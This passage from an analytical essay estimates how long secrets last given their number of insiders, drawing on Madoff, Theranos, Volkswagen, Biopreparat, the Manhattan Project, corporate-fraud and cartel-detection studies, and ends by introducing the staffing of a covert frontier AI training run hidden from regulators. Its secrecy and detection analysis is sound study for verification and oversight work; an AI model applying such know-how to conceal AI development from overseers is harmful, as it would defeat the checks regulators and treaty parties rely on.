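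A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows the problem. Ten people belong to a gang, and the police have a 5% chance of catching each of them directly in a year. Anyone they catch gives away everyone about whom he has information. An ordinary member's risk then depends on who knows about whom:

| Who holds information | Chance that the police get a given member |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows about anyone else | 5% |
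| Members form pairs and know about each other | 10% |
| One boss, with a 1% chance of being caught, knows about the other nine | 6% |
| Everyone knows about everyone | 40% |

The first arrangement is the safest but creates no trust. Pairs create trust between partners but double each person's risk. A well-hidden boss can discipline nine people while adding one percentage point of risk, though nobody has any hold over the boss. In the full model, both cells and hierarchies can be justified, depending on the circumstances, so it doesn't support the idea that total ignorance is always the best protection.

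If the police concentrate on the boss and raise the chance of catching him from 1% to 20%, each subordinate's risk rises from 6% to 24%, and the gang would then be safer in pairs. An investigator with limited resources therefore wants to know who holds the information, which may matter more than the number of members.

The model fits Biopreparat better than Los Alamos. The KGB resembled the boss in the third arrangement, because its departments in every institute kept the records and watched the staff. Oppenheimer's scientists had little need to blackmail one another. They wanted to share knowledge because it helped the work, which the model can represent only as part of a general gain in efficiency.

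### Coordinators and slow work

Whoever fits the pieces of a secret programme together has to know what they are. Los Alamos turned the products of Oak Ridge and Hanford into a bomb, and the most damaging spies worked there. Alibek gave a much fuller account than Pasechnik, who ran an institute, because Alibek worked at Biopreparat's headquarters and attended meetings with the army, the party and the Foreign Ministry.

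This limits how finely an organization can usefully divide its work. Suppose the 20 full-knowledge insiders in the example are coordinators, each of whom oversees five teams of about ten people. If the organization splits every team in half, it needs about 40 coordinators. The expected leaks from coordinators double from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, and the total rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Even if the smaller fragments make everyone else half as likely to leak, the total still rises to 0.25.

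Keeping workers ignorant can also be dangerous. In a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water makes it easier to start a chain reaction. The Army had not told them what the material was for. When officers hesitated to explain, Feynman told them, on Oppenheimer's instructions, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers there understood the danger.

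Feynman also described a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they invented better methods, worked nights and solved nine problems in three months, about nine times the earlier pace. Feynman was a gifted storyteller and had also taken over the group himself, so telling the soldiers about the bomb may not account for all of the improvement. Still, his account contradicts Groves's view that people work better when they know only their own task.

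Secrecy that keeps outsiders ignorant also lets subordinates mislead their superiors. Yeltsin complained in 1992 that some of his experts had done everything they could to keep the truth about germ weapons from him. In the 1980s, Gorbachev's government had set deadlines for destroying its stockpiles, but the military repeatedly got them extended. Because so few people had clearance, hardly anyone could check what the generals reported.

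Dividing knowledge slows work and so gives a secret more time to leak, but this rarely cancels the benefit. In the example, 1,000 fully informed people produce five expected leaks in one year, while the divided organization would take 25 years to produce as many. Even if division made all the work nine times slower, as it may have done in Feynman's group, a one-year project would produce only about 1.8 expected leaks. The delay matters more for other reasons. Nine extra months would have made the Manhattan Project too late for the war its scientists were trying to end, and every additional year gives outsiders another chance to notice a missing journal article or a row of decontamination trucks.

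## Madoff and Theranos: two firms that kept staff apart

Companies can divide knowledge among their staff in a similar way to Groves and the Soviet government, but without censors or armed guards. Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker, ran the biggest Ponzi scheme in US history, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. He kept it going for decades inside a firm where most people did ordinary work. Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, hid the failings of its technology for about two years after it began testing patients in late 2013.

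The most likely reason for the difference is that Theranos's laboratory staff had to check results as part of their job, so they could hardly avoid seeing that something was wrong. Almost no one at Madoff's firm had to check whether customers' trades had happened.

### Two businesses in one building

Madoff's firm had a real business that traded shares on its own account and stood ready to buy and sell them for others. According to the court filing *Irving H. Picard v. Saul B. Katz et al*, this trading business occupied the 18th and 19th floors of a Manhattan tower. The 17th floor housed the advisory business, which claimed to invest customers' money.

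Madoff's advisory business bought almost nothing. Its staff used past share prices to invent trades that would have earned the profit he wanted, then printed them on customers' statements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2013) of five employees, more than 4,000 accounts supposedly held about $65 billion when the firm collapsed, but the firm had only about $300 million.

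Nader Ibrahim, who looked after the computers at Madoff's firm from 2000 to 2003, recalls in a Frontline interview that about 80 people worked on the 19th floor and none of them could use the old mainframe that held the advisory accounts. Frank DiPascali, who ran the 17th floor, directly managed four or five people, and Annette Bongiorno, whose group produced customers' reports, managed three or four. An estimate in American Banker puts the whole firm at 120 people.

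The traders heard that DiPascali was making huge sums with options, which give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. They wondered why such large trades never moved the market. Ibrahim says that nobody suspected fraud and that people just wanted to know how Madoff did it. They thought the secret was a trading method.

Few employees asked questions. When someone left, Ibrahim heard Madoff wonder what that person knew. The firm also laid off fewer people than its rivals during the recession, so employees had little reason to annoy Madoff.

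Customers' money was paying for that job security, so the two sides of the firm were much less separate in their finances than in what their staff knew. Prosecutors say that stolen funds had supported the trading business since about 1998. *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (2024), an accountant's analysis for the trustee recovering money for the victims, concluded that the trading business could not have survived beyond 2002 without those funds. Madoff had called the trading business "legitimate" when he pleaded guilty, according to Financial Advisor's *Fake Profit*.

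### Two people, or fifteen

Fortune (2016) counted 15 people who had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial in connection with Madoff and his firm. Not all of them necessarily knew that the firm was running a Ponzi scheme. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted in *United States v. Bonventre* that the charges against Daniel Bonventre, the director of operations, did not require such knowledge.

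DiPascali told the FBI that he and Madoff had lied to their subordinates until the end, according to interview records described in Treasury & Risk (2012). He thought JoAnn Crupi, who tracked the bank account that held customers' money, had convinced herself that Madoff owned assets all over the world. The day before Madoff's arrest, DiPascali invented an audit to persuade Bongiorno to cash out some accounts, because he did not know how she would react to the truth.

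These statements deserve some weight because DiPascali was cooperating with prosecutors when he made them, and they weakened the prosecutors' case. The prosecutors maintained that all five employees on trial knew the firm was not investing customers' money as promised. The jury convicted all five in March 2014 (Los Angeles Times, *Five former Bernard Madoff workers convicted in case's first trial*, 2014).

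Two of the five, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, were programmers who wrote software to fill false records with random numbers. DiPascali gave them cover stories for this work. In the summer of 2006, after several drinks, they asked him whether the business was a scam. He laughed off the question, but later told the FBI he had wondered why they took so long to ask.

The programmers then urged Madoff to close the advisory business, but he refused. They accepted more pay, continued some of the work and deleted the programs they had written to deceive auditors, according to the appeal ruling. They also hinted to a colleague that he should close his own account with the firm. As at Volkswagen, people with serious doubts raised them with the boss rather than a regulator.

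The start date, like the headcount, is uncertain. When they pleaded guilty, Madoff and DiPascali dated the fraud to the 1980s or later, but DiPascali told the FBI that it began in the early 1970s. Dubinsky found no evidence that the advisory business had made real trades for its customers since the 1970s. The documents fit the earlier date better, which would mean that the secret lasted more than thirty years.

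### The warnings from outside

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, uncovered Madoff's fraud without help from inside the firm. He testified at the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009) that he first sent evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May 2000, when he put the fraud at $3 billion to $7 billion. He wrote to the SEC again in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008. Of the three people who helped him, only one, a journalist, had met Madoff or been inside his offices.

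Markopolos argued that Madoff's returns were impossibly steady and that he could not have traded as many options as he claimed. Staff at another investment firm had reached a similar conclusion in emails that the SEC found in 2004. Using only public information, they reasoned that the options exchange did not handle enough trades for Madoff's strategy and that he could not have found anyone to take the other side of such large trades privately.

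In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general summarised his report of more than 450 pages on how the agency had missed the fraud. Between June 1992 and December 2008 it received six substantial complaints, counting several from Markopolos as one. It carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party. It came close several times:

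| When | What staff could have checked | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Records of the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for banks and brokers | Got the records from Madoff instead |
| 2004–05, first examination | Trade data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's own regulator | Drafted a letter but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
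| 2004–05, second examination | Activity at an institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that there was none and did not follow it up |
| Investigation from 2006 | Madoff's options on a particular date, from the NASD | Learned that he had none and did not follow it up |
| Investigation from 2006 | Documents from Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

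Kotz blamed inexperience and poor planning, and found no evidence of corruption. The examiners were looking for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), not a Ponzi scheme. In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until he told one about the other. The examiners accepted his answers even when they made little sense.

Madoff's staff had also prepared for the examiners. Prosecutors say the staff showed the SEC invented European trading partners and showed a European accounting firm invented American ones, because each would find foreign firms harder to contact. The staff also gave auditors a list of about twenty customers, when the firm had more than 4,000.

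If each of the six complaints had an independent, even chance of convincing the SEC, the chance that all six would fail was under 2%. Each complaint's true chance was probably lower, and the complaints were not independent, because each failed examination made the next complaint less believable (a lower q in the simple model). Madoff also told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him.

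Kotz did not identify any of the complainants as an employee. In March 2008, the writer of the sixth complaint added that Madoff kept two sets of records and always carried one on his computer. This writer may have known someone close to Madoff.

### The money runs out

The scheme had nearly run out of cash twice before. In 1992 the SEC closed a fund that had been passing its clients' money to Madoff. He had to return more than $300 million, but the advisory business's main account held less than $9 million. Three longtime customers provided cash and securities, and he borrowed against the securities. In November 2005, with $13 million left and hundreds of millions due, he turned to customers again.

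That did not work in the financial crisis of 2008. By 3 November the account held about $487 million, and customers had asked to withdraw more than $1.4 billion. Madoff failed to get another bank loan or enough money from new investors. He confessed in December, and the FBI arrested him on the 11th.

Madoff's sons contacted the FBI, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harry Markopolos*. BloombergQuint's *The Madoff Players* reports that his brother Peter, who also worked at the firm, admitted that when he learned of the fraud, he helped Madoff distribute the firm's last $300 million to insiders.

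### What Theranos's laboratory staff could see

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and promised to run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood. *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015), the Wall Street Journal article that exposed the company, reported that investors valued it at $9 billion. A former senior employee told Carreyrou that in December 2014 Theranos used its own machine, the Edison, for only 15 kinds of test. The company ran about 190 others on ordinary machines, diluting the blood for some 60 of them because the samples were too small. Theranos disputed the figure of 15 but would not give another.

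Theranos had roughly 800 employees at its largest. It kept its engineers, chemists and laboratory staff in separate teams and made employees sign confidentiality agreements. It called its methods trade secrets and would not tell Carreyrou whether it diluted samples. Staff alleged that it had improperly hidden the laboratory that held its own machines. Theranos replied that federal inspectors had made no finding on that or several other allegations in the press.

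The people who ran the tests could still see the results. US laboratories must regularly analyse samples from an outside organization, which compares their results with those of other laboratories. In early 2014 Theranos's staff ran some of these samples on both the Edison and ordinary machines, and got different results on the tests for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer.

An employee asked Sunny Balwani, Theranos's president, which results to report. Balwani answered that he was "extremely irritated and frustrated" by people with no legal background interpreting regulations. Former employees say he ordered them to stop running the outside samples on Edisons and report only the ordinary machines' results. The laboratory still used Edisons for patients' samples, although the rules require laboratories to handle outside samples and patients' samples in the same way. Theranos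 said its procedures were proper and that preservatives in the outside samples could distort its machines' results.

Some of Theranos's potassium results were so high that the patients would have had to be dead. In October 2014, 29% of quality checks on Theranos's own machines fell outside the company's limits, according to Fortune (2016), citing the Wall Street Journal's account of a federal inspection. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, told the US broadcaster NPR that it was an "open secret" at Theranos that the technology did not exist, Michigan Public (2022) reports.

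### From the laboratory to the front page

In March 2014 Shultz wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory under the name Colin Ramirez. An official replied that what he described sounded like a form of cheating. The state received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories.

Shultz also complained inside the company. On 11 April, after eight months at Theranos, he emailed Holmes about doctored research and ignored quality checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Balwani's scathing reply belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics. Shultz quit the day after sending his email, according to Dark Daily (2022).

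He later became a source for Carreyrou, as did Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, and Adam Rosendorff, its former director. Carreyrou has said that he could not have broken the story without the three of them. Cheung also wrote to CMS in September 2015.

KQED reports that Theranos responded by accusing Shultz of leaking trade secrets. A company lawyer also threatened to sue the widow of Ian Gibbons, a senior scientist who died in May 2013, after she spoke to the Journal. Gibbons had told her that nothing was working. His wife therefore knew the secret before the first public test, which supports Hagen's point that people often keep such confidences to themselves.

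Carreyrou's article appeared in October 2015. CMS finished inspecting the laboratory the following month, and Theranos then voided two years of Edison results. The agency revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016, as RAPS reported.

The first known complaint reached a regulator within about six months of launch. The public learned of the problem 19 months later, so much of the two years was time outsiders took to act.

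### Why one lasted decades and the other two years

Madoff's fraud could have stayed secret because very few insiders knew about it. At Theranos, at least three insiders leaked in two years. If 50 people there could see the problem, which is only a guess, the leak rate was about 3% per person per year (three leaks in 100 person-years). The table applies that rate to Madoff's firm over 20 years, a cautious estimate of how long the fraud lasted.

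| Who knew at Madoff's firm | Person-years | Chance of no leak in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Madoff and DiPascali | 40 | 30% |
| Those two and the five employees convicted in 2014 | 140 | 1.5% |
| All 15 | 300 | 0.01% |

With two insiders, nothing else needs explaining. With seven or more, they must have been much less likely to talk than Theranos's staff.

Staff turnover may be one reason. The five employees convicted in 2014 had worked for Madoff for an average of 28 years, and Bongiorno had joined straight from high school. Shultz stayed at Theranos for eight months. Carreyrou's three main sources had all left by the time his article appeared, so they had no jobs there to lose. But Shultz quit because of what he had seen, so some of the turnover at Theranos happened because staff could see signs of the fraud.

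What people saw in their ordinary work fits the evidence better. Madoff's traders could do their jobs without learning anything about the 17th floor, and the only sign they could notice was an absence of trades. By contrast, a Theranos technician who ran a quality check could see whether the result was within the limits. O'Hara and Perez are the main exception, since their work showed them that the records were false. They stayed silent for at least two years after confronting Madoff, so seeing the evidence was not enough to make someone leak it.

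Harm to patients probably did more to make the leaks believable than to cause them. Shultz's first complaint was about cheating on the outside samples. But about a dozen doctors and nurses complained to Theranos in its first year, and another laboratory could show within days that a result was wrong. One woman went to an emergency room after Theranos reported abnormal results, and the hospital found nothing unusual. Madoff's customers, by contrast, got their money whenever they asked until late 2008, so they had no loss to report.

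Personal ties were a poor predictor of who would speak up in these two cases. Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary of state, sat on Theranos's board and sided with Holmes. His parents urged him to leave quietly, according to Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*. He leaked anyway, and Madoff's sons turned in their father. Money better explains the silence at Madoff's firm. O'Hara and Perez took extra pay, and prosecutors say accounts belonging to some of the defendants showed returns of up to 45% a year.

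The Theranos leaks also came with better evidence. In 2001, two publications questioned Madoff's returns, and his sons simply talked to the traders about the articles' sources. Carreyrou had internal emails and former employees who could explain them, so Theranos had to argue about particular tests and the machines that ran them.

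## What the cases share, and the secrets that never came out

Theranos kept its secret for two years and Madoff for at least twenty. What people saw in their daily work seemed to explain the difference better than staff turnover or family ties did. The other four cases offer a test of whether something similar holds more widely.

| Secret | Full-knowledge insiders | Years | Person-years | First known leak to an outsider | What ended the secret |
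|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About 40 | 9 | Up to 360 | An engineer told a Californian regulator in August 2015 | Road tests by outsiders, then a threat to sales |
| Daihatsu | Perhaps 20 at a time | 9 | 180 | Someone told an outside organization in April 2023 | That report and the searches that followed |
| Manhattan Project | About 1,000 at Los Alamos | 2 | 2,000 | Spies had passed on the design by mid-1945 | The US government announced the bomb |
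| Biopreparat | Perhaps 200 | 16 | 3,200 | Pasechnik defected in October 1989 | The Soviet Union collapsed |
| Madoff | 2 to 15 | At least 20 | 40 to 300 | None known before his confession in December 2008 | The money ran out |
| Theranos | Perhaps 50 | 2 | 100 | An employee wrote to a state laboratory in March 2014 | Staff talked to a reporter and to regulators |

Only the VW and Madoff headcounts are based on people whom investigators have named. The other four are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

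The number of insiders poorly predicts how long these secrets lasted. Biopreparat had about four times as many insiders as Theranos and stayed secret eight times as long. VW had perhaps twice as many as Daihatsu, yet both secrets lasted nine years. The Manhattan Project's two years don't show how long it could have stayed secret, because the government chose when to announce the bomb. Only the Madoff case, with the fewest insiders and the longest secret, fits well with the common-sense view that secrets last longer when fewer people know them.

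### Leak rates in the six cases

Dividing the known leaks by the person-years gives a leak rate for each case. Most of the cases had one leak or none, so luck could have changed these rates a great deal. The last column below therefore gives a range for each true rate. If the true rate were above the range, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few leaks, and if it were below the range, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so many.

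| Secret | Known leaks | Leak rate per year | Range that luck allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 1 | 0.28% | 0.01% to 1.3% |
| Daihatsu | 1 | 0.56% | 0.03% to 2.6% |
| Los Alamos | 4 | 0.2% | 0.07% to 0.5% |
| Biopreparat | 1 | 0.03% | 0.002% to 0.15% |
| Madoff, with seven insiders | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2.1% |
| Theranos | 3 | 3% | 0.8% to 7.8% |

The rate at Theranos is about a hundred times the rate at Biopreparat, and neither luck nor a wrong count of insiders can explain the difference. Even if all 800 or so Theranos employees had known the secret, the rate there would have been 0.19%, six times Biopreparat's. The other cases are much harder to tell apart. VW's single leak is compatible with the rate at Los Alamos and, barely, with the bottom of the range for Theranos.

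Even the lowest rate above zero, Biopreparat's, is more than seventy times the four in a million that Grimes calculated for PRISM. These rates are higher mainly because the headcounts behind them leave out most employees.

### What silence can prove

A secret that has not leaked still says something about the leak rate, because a high rate would probably have produced a leak by now. In the simple model, the chance of no leak in T person-years is exp(−pT). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with the silence:

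exp(−pT) = 0.05, and therefore p = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

When no leaks have occurred, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit of the leak rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of person-years. At VW, 40 insiders over nine years make 360 person-years. If none of them leaked in that time, the upper limit is 3/360, or about 0.8% per insider per year.

The true bound is looser, because many of the 40 learned the secret late. If 20 people knew on average, T is 180 person-years and the bound rises to 1.7%. Staying silent also became different in spring 2014, when the road test results became known and officials began asking direct questions. Counting only the years before then leaves about 155 person-years and a bound of 1.9%.

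Whether insiders decide independently matters even more. Many of VW's engineers deferred to the same few bosses, so their silence was partly one decision that many people followed. If all 40 had acted as a single person, we would have only nine person-years of evidence, and the bound would be 33% a year for the whole group. The truth lies between 0.8% and 33%, probably much nearer 0.8%, because several engineers argued with their bosses and so were clearly making up their own minds.

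The rule of three also assumes that a scheme was picked at random, and VW was not. Suppose that 100 companies each ran a scheme with 360 person-years and a true leak rate of 1%. About three of the schemes would have no leaks, by luck, and those three would be the ones later written about in books on corporate secrecy. Anyone who applied the rule to one of them would wrongly conclude that its leak rate was below 0.8%.

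### Independent checks and long careers

The number of insiders is a worse guide to a secret's survival than whether someone independent of them regularly measured what they were hiding. VW's cars faced official tests only in the laboratory, where the software could detect them. At Daihatsu, one department ran most crash tests and wrote both of the reports that a suspicious reader might have compared. The SEC never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party. British and American experts did not visit Soviet germ laboratories until 1991. All four secrets lasted at least nine years. Theranos, by contrast, had to analyse samples from an outside organization, and any hospital could repeat a patient's test.

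Independent checks can expose a secret without an insider's help, as the road tests did at VW. They also help insiders who want to talk. The checks give them something specific to report, as the outside samples did for Shultz, and make outsiders more willing to believe them, as the VW tests did.

Length of service separates the cases almost as well. Madoff's convicted employees and VW's Liang had worked there for decades, while Shultz left Theranos after eight months. Biopreparat's staff could hardly leave. There are too few cases to tell whether the checks or the length of service had more effect on whether the secrets survived.

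Research on secret groups does not settle the question either. In *Covert networks*, Oliver (2014) reviewed studies of terrorists, drug traffickers, suffragettes and other secretive groups. According to many of the studies, groups built on kinship, friendship or shared values survive attack better, which would fit the long careers at VW and Madoff's firm. But Oliver found that most such claims remain hypothetical, and that researchers disagree even about whether secret groups tend to be centralized. The independent checks have one practical advantage as a guide, because an outsider can find out whether they exist without knowing who the insiders are.

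### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

The table can include only secrets that came out, as all six did. Hagen objects that nobody can say what share of conspiracies fail without knowing how many have never come to light. An accident in 2001 gave economists a partial way around this problem for corporate fraud.

In October of that year the energy company Enron acknowledged that the SEC was looking into its dealings. Suspicion soon spread to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which checked the accounts of about a fifth of large US public companies. As Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for fraud that Andersen might have missed. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar scandals among Andersen's clients.

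In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when nobody could have foreseen the scrutiny, and that came to light between then and the end of 2003.

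The calculation needs two assumptions. Andersen's clients must have committed fraud as often as other companies, and the extra scrutiny must have uncovered all of it. The share of Andersen clients caught is then the true rate of fraud, and dividing the share of other companies caught by that figure gives the normal chance of detection:

normal chance of detection = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

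Going by the published totals, auditors exposed fraud at 7 of the 353 Andersen clients (1.98%) and 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.58%). Dividing 0.58 by 1.98 gives 0.29, so under normal scrutiny about 29% of such frauds come out. The same method gives 34% for companies that had to correct their accounts for reasons other than clerical error, 47% for securities fraud in general, and 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts.

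The lower two figures are more reliable, because new auditors are good at finding false accounts but have no special ability to find frauds such as undisclosed price-fixing. Dyck and colleagues combined them and estimated that one-third of corporate frauds come out, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%. The real share is lower if some of the Andersen clients' frauds went undetected despite the extra scrutiny.

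Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen simply had more crooked clients. They also repeated the comparison for frauds detected between 2004 and 2006, after the panic had passed, and the groups no longer differed significantly. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find in those years, and they did not.

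The study has other limits. The companies settled the lawsuits out of court, so the frauds are allegations, and some of the corrected accounts may have been honest mistakes. The sample is also small, with 21 auditor-detected frauds. But few studies look at a whole population of companies instead of a list of famous scandals, and when the researchers left out particular industries and regions, they still found that most fraud stays hidden.

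The study does not record how many people knew about each fraud, but it does show how far off a leak rate can be when it is based only on exposed secrets. Suppose that 300 schemes each have 40 insiders and would end by themselves after nine years, and that leaks expose 100 of them, after 4.2 years on average. Those 100 schemes alone give 100 leaks in about 16,800 person-years, or a leak rate of 0.6% per person per year. The 200 schemes that never leaked add 72,000 person-years, so the true rate is 0.11%, about a fifth of that estimate.

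A correction of that size would lower the rate from 0.28% to about 0.05% at VW and from 0.56% to about 0.1% at Daihatsu. These figures are rough, because the tendency to study unusually long-lived secrets biases the rates in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured by how much.

Insiders also reveal only some of the one-third of frauds that come out. In the later version of their study of who reveals fraud, which covered large US companies from 1996 to 2004, Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 17% of the frauds, industry regulators 13% and the SEC 7%, close to their 2007 figures. If a third of all frauds come out and employees reveal 17% of those, employees expose about 5.7% of all frauds. The one-third and 17% figures come from different samples, and some employees may have spoken through journalists, so the true figure could be higher. Access to information and the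 prospect of money both made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle, while concern for reputation had little effect except on journalists in big cases.

### How often the authorities catch a cartel

Companies in a price-fixing cartel secretly agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Every cartel has insiders in at least two firms, and the authorities have prosecuted hundreds of cartels, which provides far more data than six famous cases.

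Competition authorities want to know the chance of detection because it determines how large a fine must be. *Probability of cartel detection*, a study of Peru, gives the usual rule that a fine should at least equal the illegal profit divided by the chance of detection. To deter a cartel that expects to make $10 million, the fine must be at least about $67 million if the chance of detection is 15%, and $200 million if it is 5%.

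The 15% comes from a well-known estimate. In *Price Fixing* (1991), Bryant and Eckard put the chance that US authorities would indict a cartel at no more than 13% to 17% a year. They inferred this from how long the cartels in Justice Department cases had lasted, since shorter lifespans imply a higher yearly risk.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, showed that this method measures something else. A cartel can also fall apart by itself, for instance because a member cheats on the agreed price. Let d be the yearly chance that the authorities discover a cartel and f the yearly chance that it falls apart. A cartel survives the year only if it escapes both:

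chance of surviving a year = (1 − d) × (1 − f)

The durations determine this product but not d or f separately. If 85% of cartels survive each year, all the rows below fit the data equally well. The last column assumes that a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of falling apart | Cartels never discovered |
|---|---|---|
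| 15% | 0% | None |
| 10% | 5.6% | 33% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 93% |

The yearly chance of discovery is therefore at most 15%, and the data don't measure how many cartels escape detection. Economists have often missed this. A brief to a US appeals court cited such estimates as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, and Harrington admits that he misread the 15% in an earlier article.

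The durations of discovered cartels are less misleading than they look. If all cartels face the same risks, the discovered ones are a fair sample and last as long on average as the others, although many people assume they must be shorter-lived because discovery cuts them short. The average is biased only when cartels face different risks. Cartels that are easy to discover are short-lived and over-represented, which makes the average too low, while those that fall apart quickly often vanish before anyone notices them, which makes it too high. In most of the situations that Harrington and Wei simulated, the net error was under 20%. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both.

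The 15% puts an upper limit on leak rates. If 20 people knew about a typical cartel, and leaks alone ended every cartel, each person's leak rate would be about 0.8% a year. The real rate must be lower, because some cartels fall apart and the authorities discover others without an insider's help. Harrington and Wei suggest that cartels with more firms may be easier to discover because more people could let something slip, but this is a plausible assumption that they did not test.

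Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, tried to measure how often cartels are detected, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose an ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish caught carry a mark, the marked fish make up about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. Ormosi treated firms that the European Commission had caught in a cartel as marked fish. A firm caught in 1990 and 1992 but not in 1991 was presumably still there to catch in 1991, so that year counts as a miss. Comparing catches with misses gives a detection rate for each year.

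The data covered 492 firms in 110 cases up to 2005, and 94 of the firms were repeat offenders. The detection rate was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Ormosi regards these figures as upper limits, because firms that the Commission never caught are probably better at hiding. But the rates could also be too low, because a firm that stopped price-fixing for a few years and then resumed would count as having escaped detection.

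In the year after they were caught, only 29% of firms remained in the group that the Commission might catch again, compared with 88% in other years. The rest may have gone out of business, become honest or learned to hide better, and the method can't distinguish between the last two.

Newer work still has the problem that Harrington and Wei identified. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (2019), for example, uses the durations of cartels detected there between 2011 and 2018. Harrington and Wei also cite an estimate of 24% a year for more than 200 cartels in developing countries, but that could mean either that the authorities there catch more cartels or that more cartels collapse.

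Davies and Ormosi measured harm instead of counting cartels. By their cautious estimates, the authorities detect at most a sixth of the harm that cartels could do, and miss at least twice as much as they detect. This implies that at most a third of the harm cartels actually cause is detected, the same share as for corporate fraud. The match may be a coincidence, since the cartel figure comes from simulations and the fraud figure from a natural experiment.

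### Contacts and convictions

These studies treat a cartel as a single unit and contain little about the people in it. In a 1993 study, the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner examined the people in three cartels in the US heavy electrical equipment industry. General Electric, Westinghouse and other manufacturers had fixed the prices of switchgear, transformers and turbines in the 1950s. Baker and Faulkner reconstructed who had dealt with whom and compared that with who was found guilty.

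Baker and Faulkner concluded that secret groups do not follow the same logic of efficiency as legal businesses. Organizations that handle complex information usually work best when they spread decisions widely. Turbines were complicated products that took a lot of information to price, yet the turbine cartel was the most centralized of the three. The cartels for switchgear and transformers, which were simpler products, used a decentralized, two-tier system that kept senior executives away from routine meetings.

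OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* lists four things that raised a person's chance of a guilty verdict. The most important was having many direct contacts in the conspiracy, followed in order by belonging to a decentralized cartel, being a top executive in the centralized one, and being a middle manager.

Each contact is a possible witness, so the result supports Baccara and Bar-Isaac's argument that danger depends on who holds information about whom. The turbine cartel resembles their gang with a boss. But the study measured who was convicted once the authorities had found the cartels, so it does not show that a centralized cartel stays secret longer. Three cartels in one industry are also a narrow basis for a general rule.

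### Leniency for the first to confess

Contact between insiders puts a secret at greater risk when one of them can gain by confessing. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to report the others escapes some or all of the punishment, which should weaken the diffusion of responsibility among members. The United States strengthened its programme in 1993, and the European Commission introduced one in 1996.

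Counting cases before and after a leniency programme does not show whether it works because, as Ormosi points out, more cases could mean that the authorities are catching a larger share of cartels or that more firms are forming them. To address this, Miller (2009) modelled how cartels form, collapse and get caught, then looked for the changes that best explained the number of US cases between 1985 and 2005. By Ormosi's account, Miller found that the 1993 leniency programme had raised the detection rate.

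Ormosi's own results for Europe point weakly in the same direction. Detection peaked in 1993, the year of the American reform, and again in 1998, two years after the Commission's programme began. But the Commission also set up a special cartel unit in 1998, which could explain the second peak just as well. A 2002 reform of the European programme had no visible effect.

In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up. Cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because high rates made firms less patient and so more tempted to cheat one another for a quick profit.

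Both findings can be right. A firm that confesses while its cartel is still running gives up future profits, but once the cartel has collapsed, it can only gain by confessing first. In Harrington and Wei's model, leniency can therefore make a cartel much easier to discover after it has collapsed. The authorities would then learn of more cartels without ending any of them sooner. Leniency would be much less useful for stopping a secret project still under way than one might assume from the number of confessions.

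## How many people a covert frontier training run would need

A price-fixing cartel needs only a few people in each firm, but secretly developing an advanced AI model is usually assumed to take dozens of engineers. That assumption needs checking because, in the simple model, a hundred insiders are much less likely to keep a secret than ten.

A frontier training run trains an AI model near the limit of current capability. Over weeks or months, software running on thousands of specialized chips adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. A covert project is AI development hidden from a regulator, or from the other parties to an agreement that forbids it.

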